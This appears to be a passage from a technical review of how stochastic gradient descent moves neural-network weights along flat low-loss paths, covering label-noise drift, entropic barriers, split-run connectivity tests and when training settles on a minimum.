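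After the first few epochs, the training loss was close to zero all along both of these paths, while the loss on held-out pictures changed. Training had therefore passed above one connected valley floor, and some parts of the floor did better on new data than others. This is more direct evidence than a path fitted between two finished networks, because the weights actually travelled this way. But it doesn't show what moved them. Most of the movement happened while the training loss was still falling, so the ordinary slope of the loss may have caused much of it.

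### When the noise fades

In the two-weight example, fresh label noise keeps the drift going. Without noise, the error r goes to zero as the network fits its one example, and the factor 1 − η²r² goes to one. Suppose noiseless training starts at (2, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1. The error falls from 1 to 0.52, then 0.30, then 0.18. By the time the error vanishes, the imbalance has dropped only from 3 to about 2.96, and gradient descent stops at roughly (1.81, 0.55), still far from the flattest point.

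Blanc and colleagues describe the same thing in larger models. Without label noise, training stops soon after it reaches its first solution with zero error, and the result depends heavily on the starting weights. They also point out that fresh noise of ±δ on a label is equivalent to including the example twice in the training set, once labelled y + δ and once y − δ. Data that the network cannot fit perfectly sustains the drift, and adding label noise is only one way to produce such data.

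This greatly reduces the earlier drift estimate for classifiers that fit their training images closely. In the coin model, gradient noise at a confident prediction was about H/B multiplied by the loss. If the same holds for a network with a training loss of 0.0162, like the ResNet-20s at the ends of the AutoNEB paths, its noise is about 60 times weaker than H/B, and the illustrative drift of 20 in 100,000 steps shrinks to about 0.3. I therefore expect most of the drift in such networks to happen before the training loss gets very low.

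The original argument applies only to networks with almost no training loss left, because premise 5 arguably becomes true only at the end of training, once the network fits every example. In ordinary text, the preceding words rarely determine the next one, so a language model never reaches that point and its gradient noise never disappears.

Many training runs also include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which pushes along a flat path even without noise. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* adds it as a drift proportional to the part of the weight vector that lies along the surface of minima. In the two-weight example, a penalty of (γ/2)(u² + v²) with γ = 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the imbalance by 0.01% per step and halves it in about 6,900 steps. That is about 30 times slower than with label noise, but weight decay doesn't fade as the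 loss falls. Whether this counts against premise 5 depends partly on how a flat path is defined, because a path with constant training loss isn't flat once the penalty is included.

### Where the drift leads

In every example so far, the drift has led towards flatter minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* argues that this is a side effect, and that SGD really reduces the fluctuation of its own gradients. The argument starts from a modified loss:

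F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) × the average of ‖∇L_batch(θ)‖²

where L_batch is the loss on a random minibatch. The extra term corrects, to first order, for the fact that SGD takes finite steps. At a minimum of L the average gradient is zero, so the extra term is simply η/4 times the total variance of the gradient noise. If the noise covariance is H/B, this is η/(4B) times the sum of the curvatures, which matches the effective potential of the trough. Lower fluctuation and lower sharpness then mean the same thing.

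They come apart when a network has several outputs and some of their labels are noisier than others. Take a network that should copy two inputs to two outputs. Hidden neuron i receives input i with weight aᵢ and passes it to output i with weight 1/aᵢ, so every choice of a₁ and a₂ gives the same function and the same loss. Let the label noise have variance λ₁ = 1.98 on the first output and λ₂ = 0.02 on the second. Apart from constant factors, and counting the connections whose weight is zero, the two quantities are:

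sharpness = a₁² + 1/a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₂²

fluctuation = a₁² + λ₁/a₁² + a₂² + λ₂/a₂²

Sharpness is lowest when a₁ and a₂ are both 1, where sharpness and fluctuation both equal 4. Fluctuation is lowest at a₁ = 1.19 and a₂ = 0.38, where it is 3.1 and sharpness is 9.3. If SGD minimises fluctuation, it moves along a path of constant loss from the flattest minimum to one more than twice as sharp.

The reason is that the second hidden neuron also connects to the noisy first output. The weight on that connection is zero, but its gradient still fluctuates in proportion to the neuron's signal. A smaller a₂ weakens the signal and so reduces this noise. The weight from the neuron to the second output then has to grow, which raises the curvature but adds little noise, because the labels for that output are nearly exact.

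In the paper's exactly solvable model, a network of any number of linear layers, the minima with the least fluctuation are the flattest possible only if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs. Otherwise, their sharpness grows with κ, the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. It grows at least as fast as √κ and at most in proportion to κ, so uneven enough noise leads to arbitrarily sharp minima. This is consistent with the earlier theorems about label noise, which concern networks with a single output, where the noise can't be uneven.

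Experiments support this. When the researchers made the label noise more uneven, sharpness rose in linear networks, ordinary ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, for both squared error and cross-entropy. It levelled off when the noise was extremely uneven, which they attribute to training runs that were too short. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training. This is good evidence that gradient noise caused the sharpening, since the full-batch gradient is zero at every minimum.

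They suggest that something similar could happen in language models. A common word such as "the" is often easy to predict, while nouns and verbs are much harder, so the noise is very uneven across the vocabulary. This is plausible, but they tested it only in small models with controlled label noise. A review by Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, argues that reducing gradient variance usually favours flat regions, but that uneven label noise can reverse this effect.

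The theory's weak point is that it identifies the minima with the least fluctuation and assumes that SGD goes there, without following SGD's motion. It also includes only the first correction in the learning rate, so it may fail when the learning rate is large.

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, tested the assumption more strictly by training a network to copy its input, with noise on the labels. Each layer adds its result to its own input, so the network would copy perfectly if all its weights were zero. With one input and two layers, the minima again form the curve uv = 1, where u and v are now the layers' total multipliers. SGD quickly reached the curve, then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started.

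They then used 16 inputs and noise of a different strength on each output. If SGD minimises fluctuation, the first layer should stretch its inputs by the fourth roots of the noise variances, as in the two-output example, where 0.38 is the fourth root of 0.02. The trained networks matched this closely. With three layers, the theory predicts that the middle layer stretches all directions equally and only the outer two layers depend on the noise, and the networks matched this too.

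How the weights are parameterized also changes the outcome. Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, and the network could still represent the same functions. But the gradient for each factor now contains the other factor, so when both are zero, every gradient is zero and there is no noise. Starting from the same functions as before, SGD drove these products towards zero without weight decay. They also collapsed in networks with ReLU units.

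These models are small and were trained on unlimited fresh examples at a constant learning rate, and no one has yet proved that SGD converges to the predicted minima. The predictions were also less accurate when the correlations between inputs weren't aligned with the noise on the outputs. So gradient fluctuations predict where the drift leads better than sharpness does, but not yet reliably.

Even where the theory works, it may not single out one minimum. When the noise was equally strong on all 16 outputs, the fluctuation was lowest whenever the first layer rotated or reflected its input without stretching it and the second layer undid this. Infinitely many pairs of layers do this, and SGD ended at a different one in each run, on the same side of the range as its starting weights. Adding weight decay broke the tie, and the layers came close to leaving their inputs unchanged.

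## Why noisy training stays near the ends of a flat path

Training runs seem to settle in one region and stay there, even when no loss barrier separates the minimum there from another. Di Carlo and colleagues attribute this to the drift described above. On the paths they measured, the curvature is lowest near the two ends, so noise across the path pushes the weights back towards the nearer end.

### How trained weights move

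Di Carlo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison between neural networks and glasses as evidence that training settles. A glass forms when a liquid cools so fast that its molecules get stuck before they can form a crystal. Each molecule rattles in place for a long time, trapped by its neighbours, and the glass takes longer to rearrange as it gets older. Physicists call this slowdown "ageing".

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for the same behaviour in training. They trained four networks on standard image sets, among them a small convolutional classifier with about 60,000 weights and a ResNet-18 with about 20 million. The learning rate never changed, and most runs continued long after the network had classified every training image correctly. They recorded the weights at step s and again t steps later, then averaged the squared change over all M weights:

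Δ(s, s + t) = [(w₁(s) − w₁(s + t))² + … + (w_M(s) − w_M(s + t))²] / M

While the loss was falling, the networks aged: the later the first measurement, the longer the weights took to move a given distance. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. From then on, the weights moved roughly as in diffusion, at a speed that depended on the strength of the gradient noise. (The ResNet-18 runs were too short to show this last stage clearly.)

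Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that the slowdown comes from a growing number of flat directions rather than loss barriers. One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons. Theory suggests that a network this wide has no barriers, yet it slowed down like the others. When they cut that layer to ten neurons, the loss stayed high and the weights got stuck for long periods, as in a real glass.

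So the experiment shows that the weights move slowly late in training, but not that they stay in one region. Δ adds up the movement of all the weights without showing its direction. The large networks also lacked the plateau in Δ that trapping would produce. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, likewise found ageing at low temperatures but no caging, although they trained with Langevin dynamics, a physicist's model of random motion, instead of SGD. Yang and colleagues' runs ended in separate clusters, which is better evidence that training settles, though it comes from one small network.

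### Curvature rises between the minima

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for the cause on the low-loss paths. They trained several copies of Wide ResNet-16-4, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Each run lasted 200 epochs, with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell in four stages. They then joined pairs of minima with AutoNEB, running it more than once with different random draws, and measured the curvature at the pivots.

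The Hessian of such a network is too large to store, but multiplying it by a vector takes little more computation than a gradient. To find the largest eigenvalue, the researchers started with a random vector and repeatedly multiplied it by the Hessian, rescaling it each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction of greatest curvature, and the factor by which its length changes at each multiplication approaches the largest eigenvalue. They estimated the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, from the Fisher matrix.

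Both measures rose sharply from the ends of the path towards the interior. The loss, however, dropped between the first pivot and the second, then stayed about level, so it was often lower inside the path than at the minima. The larger eigenvalues, estimated from 1,024 training images, all increased together, which means the valley narrows in many directions at once.

The Fisher matrix can approximate the Hessian poorly once a network has memorised its labels. The largest eigenvalue is more reliable here because it is computed directly from the Hessian, and it shows the same rise.

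Sharpness often increases as the loss falls, so the lower loss may explain some of the higher curvature. It can't explain all of it, because Di Carlo and colleagues found that the curvature keeps rising after the loss has levelled off. A difference in how the ends and the interior were trained could also contribute.

### Networks released on the path

To observe the push directly, the researchers placed networks at points inside one of these paths and let SGD move them. Ordinary SGD moved the networks off the path, so the researchers used projected SGD, which repeatedly takes 15 ordinary steps and then moves the weights to the nearest point on the path.

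Projecting the weights back onto the path after every step would hide the effect, because the push comes from the slope of the loss on either side of the path. Fifteen steps without projection give noise time to move the weights off the path.

Fifteen steps are enough for the steepest directions only. With a learning rate of 0.02, as in most of the tests, the trough model gives the following shares of the push that each direction would exert without projection:

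| Curvature across the path | Share of the full push |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 3% |

The experiment therefore probably understates the total push.

Even so, the networks moved back to the nearer end of the path, and those released deeper inside took longer to return. The loss rises on the last stretch before the end, so its ordinary slope can't explain why they went all the way there.

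As the theory predicts, networks returned faster when training was noisier, with smaller batches or larger learning rates. A larger learning rate also moves the network further per step regardless of noise, so Di Carlo and colleagues compared the runs by the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. They still found a faster return at larger learning rates.

They also measured how long the distance from the end took to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). This time grew roughly exponentially with batch size, whereas the averaging argument alone predicts proportional growth. A likely reason is the uphill stretch, whose slope opposes the push. Larger batches weaken the push but not the slope, so progress slows more than it would on level ground.

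Adam and SGD with momentum brought the networks back faster than plain SGD. The momentum result agrees with Cowsik and colleagues' calculation that momentum speeds up drift. The Adam result is harder to interpret because Adam rescales the step for each weight, so the same nominal learning rate doesn't produce the same amount of noise as in SGD.

The release tests all used the same path between one pair of minima. For that path they are strong evidence, because the networks moved toward lower curvature even though the loss increased, and they moved faster with more noise.

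### The height of an entropic barrier

Di Carlo and colleagues call the rise in curvature an entropic barrier, meaning a stretch of path that noisy training avoids even though the loss there is low. Its height is easiest to calculate for noise of equal strength T in all directions. Each sideways direction with curvature g then adds (T/2) ln g to the effective potential. If the curvature in one direction doubles between the end of the path and the middle, the barrier is

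(T/2) ln 2 ≈ 0.35T

and if it doubles in ten directions, the barrier is about 3.5T. In the long run, runs are then 32 times less common in the middle than on an equally long stretch at the end. The number has a simple geometric meaning. Doubling a curvature narrows the cloud of runs by a factor of √2 in that direction, so doubling ten of them leaves 1/32 of the room.

| Directions whose curvature doubles | Barrier | Density in the middle, relative to the ends |
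|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35T | 71% |
| 10 | 3.5T | 3% |
| 100 | 35T | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

A barrier of 3.5T makes training spend less time in the middle of the path, but it doesn't make crossings extremely rare. Di Carlo and colleagues describe crossings as "statistically extremely unlikely", which requires the curvature to rise in many directions or by a large factor. Their measurements make this plausible, since many of the eigenvalues rise.

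Entropic barriers also respond differently from loss barriers when the noise changes. If the noise becomes ten times weaker, a loss barrier becomes ten times higher relative to the noise, and crossings become exponentially rarer. An entropic barrier shrinks in proportion to the noise, so training remains 32 times less likely to be in the middle of the path than near the ends. Weaker noise still slows all movement, so a short run may never reach this ratio.

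SGD's noise isn't equal in all directions, and this makes the confinement much stronger. With noise proportional to the Hessian, the push depends on the sum of the curvatures across the path, while the noise along the path is weak. Call the rise in that sum ΔS, and suppose the remaining noise along the path is what a direction of curvature h would have. Then:

barrier / noise strength along the path = (ηΔS/4B) / (ηh/2B) = ΔS/(2h)

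The learning rate and batch size cancel in the ratio of the barrier to the noise strength. If ten curvatures double from 10 to 20, ΔS is 100. With h = 0.001, the barrier is 50,000 times the noise strength, and no run would cross it. Even with h = 10, the barrier is 5 times the noise strength, so a run is about 150 times less likely to be in the middle than at the ends.

### Training as a balance of loss and entropy

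Physicists describe this kind of competition with the free energy:

F = U − TS

Here U is the average energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy, which measures how widely a system spreads over its possible states. At a fixed temperature, a physical system settles where F is lowest, even if U is lower somewhere else. In training, U is the average loss and S is the spread of the cloud of runs.

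*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) calculates the entropy for a valley with curvature a. If the noise doesn't depend on the curvature, the width of the cloud is proportional to 1/√a, so its entropy is −½ ln a plus a constant. Doubling ten curvatures lowers S by about 3.5 and raises F by about 3.5T, the same barrier as before. A network at the middle of such a path can therefore lower its free energy by returning to the end, as long as the loss at the end is less than 3.5T higher than at the middle. This would explain why the released networks moved uphill.

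In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested the free-energy idea on whole training runs. They trained small and large versions of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, holding the weight vector at a fixed length and using up to 28 learning rates, each kept constant throughout a run. Nobody can measure entropy directly in so many dimensions, so they estimated it from the distances between 1,000 successive snapshots of the weights. For each learning rate, they looked for a temperature at which that run had lower free energy than every other run.

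The small networks, which could not fit all their training data, had such a temperature over a wide range of learning rates, and it rose with the learning rate. The large networks behaved the same way at moderate learning rates. At low learning rates, they converged towards a minimum and their temperature fell towards zero, because the gradient noise faded as they fitted every example.

This is a fairly weak test. The researchers chose each temperature to make the free energy lowest at the observed run, so the test succeeds whenever the loss rises more and more steeply as the entropy rises. It also compares runs at different learning rates rather than points along a path.

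The same group extended the analogy in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025), which proves that SGD minimises the free energy if the noise is equally strong in all directions. For real minibatch noise, a different function has to replace the training loss as the energy, and nobody has a formula for it except in special cases.

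They also tested a prediction about how entropy changes with the learning rate and weight decay, and it held to within about 3% in a slimmed-down ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights. But the prediction would hold in any network where the length of the weight vector is proportional to the fourth root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, and the vector's direction depends only on the product of the two. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether runs avoid places with high curvature.

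A more basic problem is that the free-energy argument assumes thermal equilibrium, in which equal numbers of runs move in each direction between any two places. Huang and Deng point out in their review that SGD can violate this condition, since runs can keep circulating after the loss has settled. The free energy is useful for explaining why a noisy network might climb, but the evidence for confinement under SGD comes mainly from the release experiments.

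The vanishing temperature of large networks also matters for those experiments. Once a network fits every example and the learning rate is low, the noise and the push towards the ends both fade, so the network stays where it is because little moves it.

### Would another route be flatter?

AutoNEB searches for paths with low loss, not low curvature, so the path it found may be narrower than necessary. Many other paths exist. Garipov and colleagues found two between the same pair of networks whose bends were more than half as far apart as the networks themselves. As with loss barriers, the entropic barrier on one path is only an upper bound on the barrier along the best path. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and leave better ways of sampling paths to future work. They also point out that straight low-loss lines between networks that shared part of their training have a similar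 bump in curvature.

A route could also be narrow simply because the weight vector gets shorter along it. Wide ResNets contain normalisation layers, which cancel any change in the overall scale of the weights before them. Halving the length of those weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but quadruples the curvature. If two weight vectors have the same length and point at right angles to each other, the midpoint between them is 71% as long, which is enough to double the curvature. AutoNEB's paths bend away from the straight line, so they may avoid some of this shrinkage.

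Gradient noise also lengthens such weight vectors, so if the weights are shorter in the middle of a path, noise would push a network from there back towards the ends. This drift would be real, but it might not occur on a path that kept the weights at full length. Di Carlo and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the valley narrowing while the weights stay the same length.

The ends are also atypical points. SGD reached them after 200 epochs, with a lot of noise early on, and noise tends to move the weights to flatter regions. The pivots between them got much less training, and AutoNEB controlled their positions. Almost any point that SGD did not reach on its own might be sharper than one that it did.

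This objection may explain the bump, but it doesn't weaken the push. It does limit how far the result generalises. All the minima in these tests came from the same training recipe, so both ends of each path were about equally likely to be flat. On a path from a sharp minimum to a flat one, the curvature might fall the whole way, and the drift would then carry a network to the flat end instead of sending it back. The path that Gotmare and colleagues found between networks trained with batch sizes of 100 and 4,000 would be a good place to test this.

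Projection is also artificial. It shows which way the push points along the path, but without projection the network leaves the path, and the release tests don't show where it ends up. It might go around the narrow stretch through another part of the low-loss region.

Di Carlo and colleagues tested only residual networks that classify images. The nearest evidence for language models comes from Liu and colleagues, who pretrained GPT-2 small (124 million weights) with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, all changing to the same final rate. If only the slope of the valley floor moves the weights along it, runs whose learning rates add up to the same total over training should end at about the same loss. An entropic push would make their losses differ, because it grows with the learning rate.

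The losses nearly matched but were slightly lower for the smaller learning rates. Liu and colleagues infer that the valley narrows a little in the downhill direction and that noise pushes back only weakly. Their runs covered only the early part of training, when the loss was still falling, and they expect the push could grow as valleys get sharper. This experiment does not establish whether entropic barriers separate the minima of language models.

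### Little crossing, for a different reason

Xie and colleagues argue that probability hardly crosses a flat path because SGD has almost no noise along it. Their conclusion looks right for the path where Di Carlo and colleagues released their networks, but their explanation is incomplete. If weak noise along the path were the only influence, a network placed in the middle would stay there. It moved to one of the ends instead, so premise 5, that nothing else moves probability along these paths, is false in this case.

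Runs that land on the path drift to the minimum on their side of the point of highest curvature, so the path affects which minimum training selects. A theory based only on escapes over saddles can be right that few runs cross that point and still leave out this effect.

Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may also keep SGD away from minima that generalise badly, though they haven't tested this. Such a barrier would work in both directions, so it could hold a run near a bad minimum if the run started on that side.

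If the curvature has no peak between two minima, both the reasoning and the conclusion of Xie and colleagues fail. Noise then pushes the weights steadily from the sharper minimum to the flatter one, and at low learning rates this takes far fewer steps than escaping over a loss barrier.

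## When in training the minimum is chosen

Escapes over loss barriers and drift along flat paths can decide which minimum a run reaches only if they happen before that minimum is settled. If the first few epochs fix the region where a run will end, a theory of later escapes describes rare events. To test whether the region is fixed that early, researchers copy a partly trained network, train the copies separately and compare where they end up.

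### Splitting a run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the test for image classifiers:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and finish training both, each with its own random data order and random distortions of the pictures.
3. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the finished copies.
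4. Subtract the average error of the two copies from the highest error on the line.

They counted the copies as linearly connected if the result was below two percentage points. With k = 0, the copies share only their starting weights. For every network except LeNet, the error between such copies rose to the level of random guessing. Later splits gave lower barriers, and the copies became linearly connected early in training:

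| Network | Data | Copies connected from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

A later split also leaves the copies less time to separate, which could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, training the copies for the full length after every split and restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiments.

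The ResNet-20 runs are strong evidence against frequent late escapes. The learning rate stayed at 0.1 until step 32,000, so copies that split at step 2,000 trained for 30,000 steps with strong noise that could have moved them into separate regions. They still ended up linearly connected.

The evidence is weaker for the ImageNet networks, because the table uses test error. Measured by training error, the ResNet-50 copies became connected later, and the Inception-v3 copies did not become connected at any split Frankle and colleagues tried. The two-point threshold is also loose, because a rise in loss too small to change the error noticeably can still be a high barrier when the noise is weak.

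More fundamentally, the split-run test cannot detect movement that both copies share. Diffusion would carry the copies apart, but drift pushes them in the same direction, so they could travel far together and still be linearly connected at the end. The test therefore shows when random differences stop determining which region the weights end up in, but not when the weights stop moving towards flatter regions.

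Linearly connected copies of a network aren't identical. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025), the loss on the line between two copies changes from a hill to a valley as the copies split later in training, so networks in the middle of the line have lower loss than either copy. *Flat oceans* (2026) splits small MNIST networks, trains the copies to epoch 500, and separately measures whether the loss stays low on the line and whether the networks compute similar functions.

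### Changing a single weight

Different data orders keep pushing the copies apart for the rest of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this difference. They copied a ResNet-20 during training on CIFAR-10, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both on the same minibatches in the same order, so any barrier between the finished copies must come from that one change.

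At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale, or changing just one weight, was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Past the halfway point, only a very large change, about 10% of the initial scale, produced a barrier.

These barriers probably don't come from differences in neuron order. Matching the neurons of the two copies didn't lower the barriers, although the same method does lower them somewhat between networks with different starting weights. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies learned different functions, but acknowledge that a better matching method might find a lower barrier.

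This early sensitivity arises because training magnifies any small difference between the copies, whether it comes from minibatch noise or another disturbance. Neither escape nor drift along a flat path explains it. Escape theory describes runs that have already settled in a valley, and at this stage the network hasn't settled. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, so the magnification differs from textbook chaos.

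The length of the sensitive period depends on the training method. Larger batches and a longer warm-up (the opening stage in which the learning rate rises to its full value) shortened it. Adam and weight decay made training more sensitive. Changes at the very start of training led to loss barriers even in a wide, shallow network with ten times the usual warm-up.

### Loss barriers disappear before curvature barriers

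Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the split-run test with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, measuring both the loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of curvature, along the line between the copies. For each quantity, they divided the highest value on the line by the lowest. By this ratio, the loss varied more than the curvature after early splits, but after later splits the loss was nearly level while the curvature still rose between the copies. They found the same pattern with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

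They infer that training has two phases. The slope of the loss first moves the weights into a low-loss region, and entropic barriers then help determine where in that region the weights stay. This fits the split-run results, since two copies of the network can share a low-loss region and still have a stretch of higher curvature between them.

The experiment shows that curvature barriers last longer than loss barriers, but not that they control the late stage of training. The two ratios don't measure how strongly each kind of barrier acts on SGD. The effect of a loss barrier depends on its size relative to the noise, and the effect of a curvature barrier depends on how many directions become steeper.

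Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest that small entropic forces could have outsized effects, because small changes to the weights can alter which region training ends in. But that sensitivity falls steeply within the first 0.5% of training, and curvature barriers become the larger of the two only for later splits. By then, the early instability does little to amplify an entropic force, so its effect has to accumulate over time.

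### When the final solution freezes

Yang and colleagues split the run differently, in a way that can detect movement that two copies would share. They trained a small network on MNIST using SGD with a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 50. At many points along the run, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, each copy descended into the valley below it. The endpoints therefore show where the run would have finished if the noise had stopped at each of those points.

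Copies made later in training ended at flatter points with lower test loss, until the improvement levelled off.

To find out when the run had settled, Yang and colleagues compared the test images that each pair of endpoints got wrong:

overlap = images both get wrong / images at least one gets wrong

For example, if two networks each get 200 images wrong and share 150 of those mistakes, the overlap is 150/250, or 0.6. Unlike distance in weight space, this measure doesn't change if a network's neurons are reordered. The freezing time is the earliest point after which every pair of later endpoints has an overlap above a chosen threshold. In most settings, the run froze by the time it first classified every training image correctly.

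They then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs at each setting. To compare learning rates fairly, they multiplied the number of steps before freezing by the learning rate. By this measure, runs with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size froze later, and their endpoints were flatter on average. Test accuracy varied little on this easy task, although the best of the 20 runs tended to be more accurate when the noise was stronger.

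The changing endpoints show that the final minimum was not yet determined, but they don't show that the run was crossing barriers. Yang and colleagues describe the early movement as valley hopping, but a run still descending a broad slope above several valleys could also produce different endpoints, because each copy would drop into whichever valley lay beneath it. The overlap in mistakes may also rise simply because better networks fail mainly on the same few difficult images.

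Noise isn't always linked to flatness either. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, solutions trained with larger learning rates lay in sharper minima, as measured by the eight largest Hessian eigenvalues. Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on one small network, with an additional test on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

### Two valleys that separate during training

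To explain the freezing, Yang and colleagues built a landscape with two coordinates. Training mainly moves in the y direction, and x separates the two valleys:

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x − g₁(y))/f₁(y) for x ≥ 0

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x + g₂(y))/f₂(y) for x < 0

The valley bottoms are at x = g₁/2 and x = −g₂/2, and the curvatures across them are 2/f₁ and 2/f₂. At y = 0 the two valleys coincide. As y increases, they move apart and become flatter, while the barrier between them grows. The valleys are always equally deep, but the one on the right is flatter by a constant factor γ = f₁/f₂.

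Suppose y stopped changing. Runs would cross back and forth until the odds of finding one in the flatter valley settled at about

odds = √γ × exp((γ − 1)A)

where A is the barrier height divided by the noise strength in the sharper valley. This is a stationary distribution like the one that Xie and colleagues calculate from escape times. Stronger noise makes A smaller, so it weakens the preference for the flatter valley.

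But y keeps changing during training. While the barrier is low, runs cross it often enough that the odds adjust as the valleys change. Once crossings become too rare, the odds stay fixed. With stronger noise, crossings continue until the barrier is higher. In the approximate solution, multiplying the noise by four raises the value of A at which the run freezes by ln 2, or about 0.7.

Take γ = 2 and suppose that a run with the original noise freezes when A is 4:

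| Noise | Stage of training | A | Odds of the flatter valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original freezing point | 4 | 77 to 1 |
| Four times as strong | Same stage | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Four times as strong | Its own, later freezing point | 4.7 | 154 to 1 |

The second row shows what a stationary calculation predicts for a fixed landscape, and the third shows what the run reaches. This resolves the earlier conflict between the escape formula and the usual finding that small batches lead to flatter minima. The approximation requires a barrier that can grow high enough to stop the crossings. In simulations of 2,000 runs per setting, half starting on each side, the share that ended in the flatter valley also rose with the noise.

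The explanation is convincing within the model, but Yang and colleagues chose a landscape in which barriers grow and valleys flatten as training proceeds. With only two coordinates, the only way around the barrier is back up towards the point where the valleys meet. The model therefore can't show how much drift along a low-loss path around the barrier would add to the crossings.

### Whether training reaches equilibrium

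Escape times give the probability of ending in each valley only if training lasts long enough for runs to cross between valleys many times. In the worked example for the escape formula, leaving the sharper valley took about 20 million steps, whereas the ResNet-20 runs of Frankle and colleagues lasted 63,000. The example's numbers were only illustrative, but they make it doubtful that training runs cross often enough to reach equilibrium.

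*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) found that once the length of the weight vector had settled, further training at the same settings changed neither the average error nor the distribution of the network's outputs on individual examples. The paper conjectures that the outputs of networks with normalisation layers reach an equilibrium after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 20,000 steps, or about 51 epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128.

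Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, reconcile this fast equilibrium with slow escape. They study the continuous version of SGD for normalised networks and divide the landscape into basins. Noise-free descent from anywhere in a basin leads to the same connected set of minima. They prove that the cloud of runs spreads into a stable distribution within its starting basin in roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, apart from slowly growing factors. With probability close to one, a run then stays in that basin for a time that grows like

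exp(C/√(ηλ))

where C is a constant that depends on the landscape and the noise. The proof gives no value for C. At the settings above, C = 0.1 would give about 1.4 million steps, and C = 1 would give about 10⁶¹. A practical training run can therefore look settled without having explored any other basin. The equilibrium that people observe is local, and the one that compares all basins comes exponentially later.

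This supports the view that escapes from one basin to another are too slow to matter late in training, but it gives no reason to ignore flat paths. Two minima joined by a strictly flat path lie in the same connected set, so the exponential bound doesn't apply to travel between them. The proof of the local equilibrium assumes that gradient noise acts in every direction along the set of minima, except the one that changes only the overall scale of the weights. Xie and colleagues assume instead that SGD has no noise along a flat path. If they are right, the theorem doesn't guarantee that runs mix within a basin.

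Li and colleagues tested their prediction on a network with 1,786 weights and 1,280 MNIST images. They ran SGD 15 times from each of two random starts, for 800,000 steps per run. The average squared distance between runs levelled off at a much higher value for runs from different starts than for runs from the same start. A similar experiment with CIFAR-10 images gave the same result. This agrees with the idea of two local equilibria, but reordering a network's neurons also changes its raw distance from other networks without changing its function, so the two groups of runs could be far apart and still have learned similar functions.

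If runs reached a global equilibrium, their starting weights wouldn't matter. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, varying the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. They used plain SGD with an initial learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128. Every setting reached more than 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap.

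A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random image distortions removed the gap, and test accuracy was 94.2%. Das and colleagues explain the difference by summing η²/B over all training steps, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Noise-driven drift along a flat path depends on the same ratio. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs makes the sum about 17 times larger, while raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 makes it 10,000 times larger. Weight decay separately erases the starting scale at a rate proportional to ηλ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient.

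These results show that the number of epochs is a poor measure of when the minimum is chosen. A run at a low learning rate can keep the effects of its starting weights almost indefinitely, whereas a noisy run loses some of them much sooner. But this experiment measures only how accuracy depends on the scale of the starting weights, and networks with equal accuracy can still be at different minima. Larger starting weights also make each step relatively smaller in a network with normalisation layers, which may account for part of the gap.

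### Language models and the river valley

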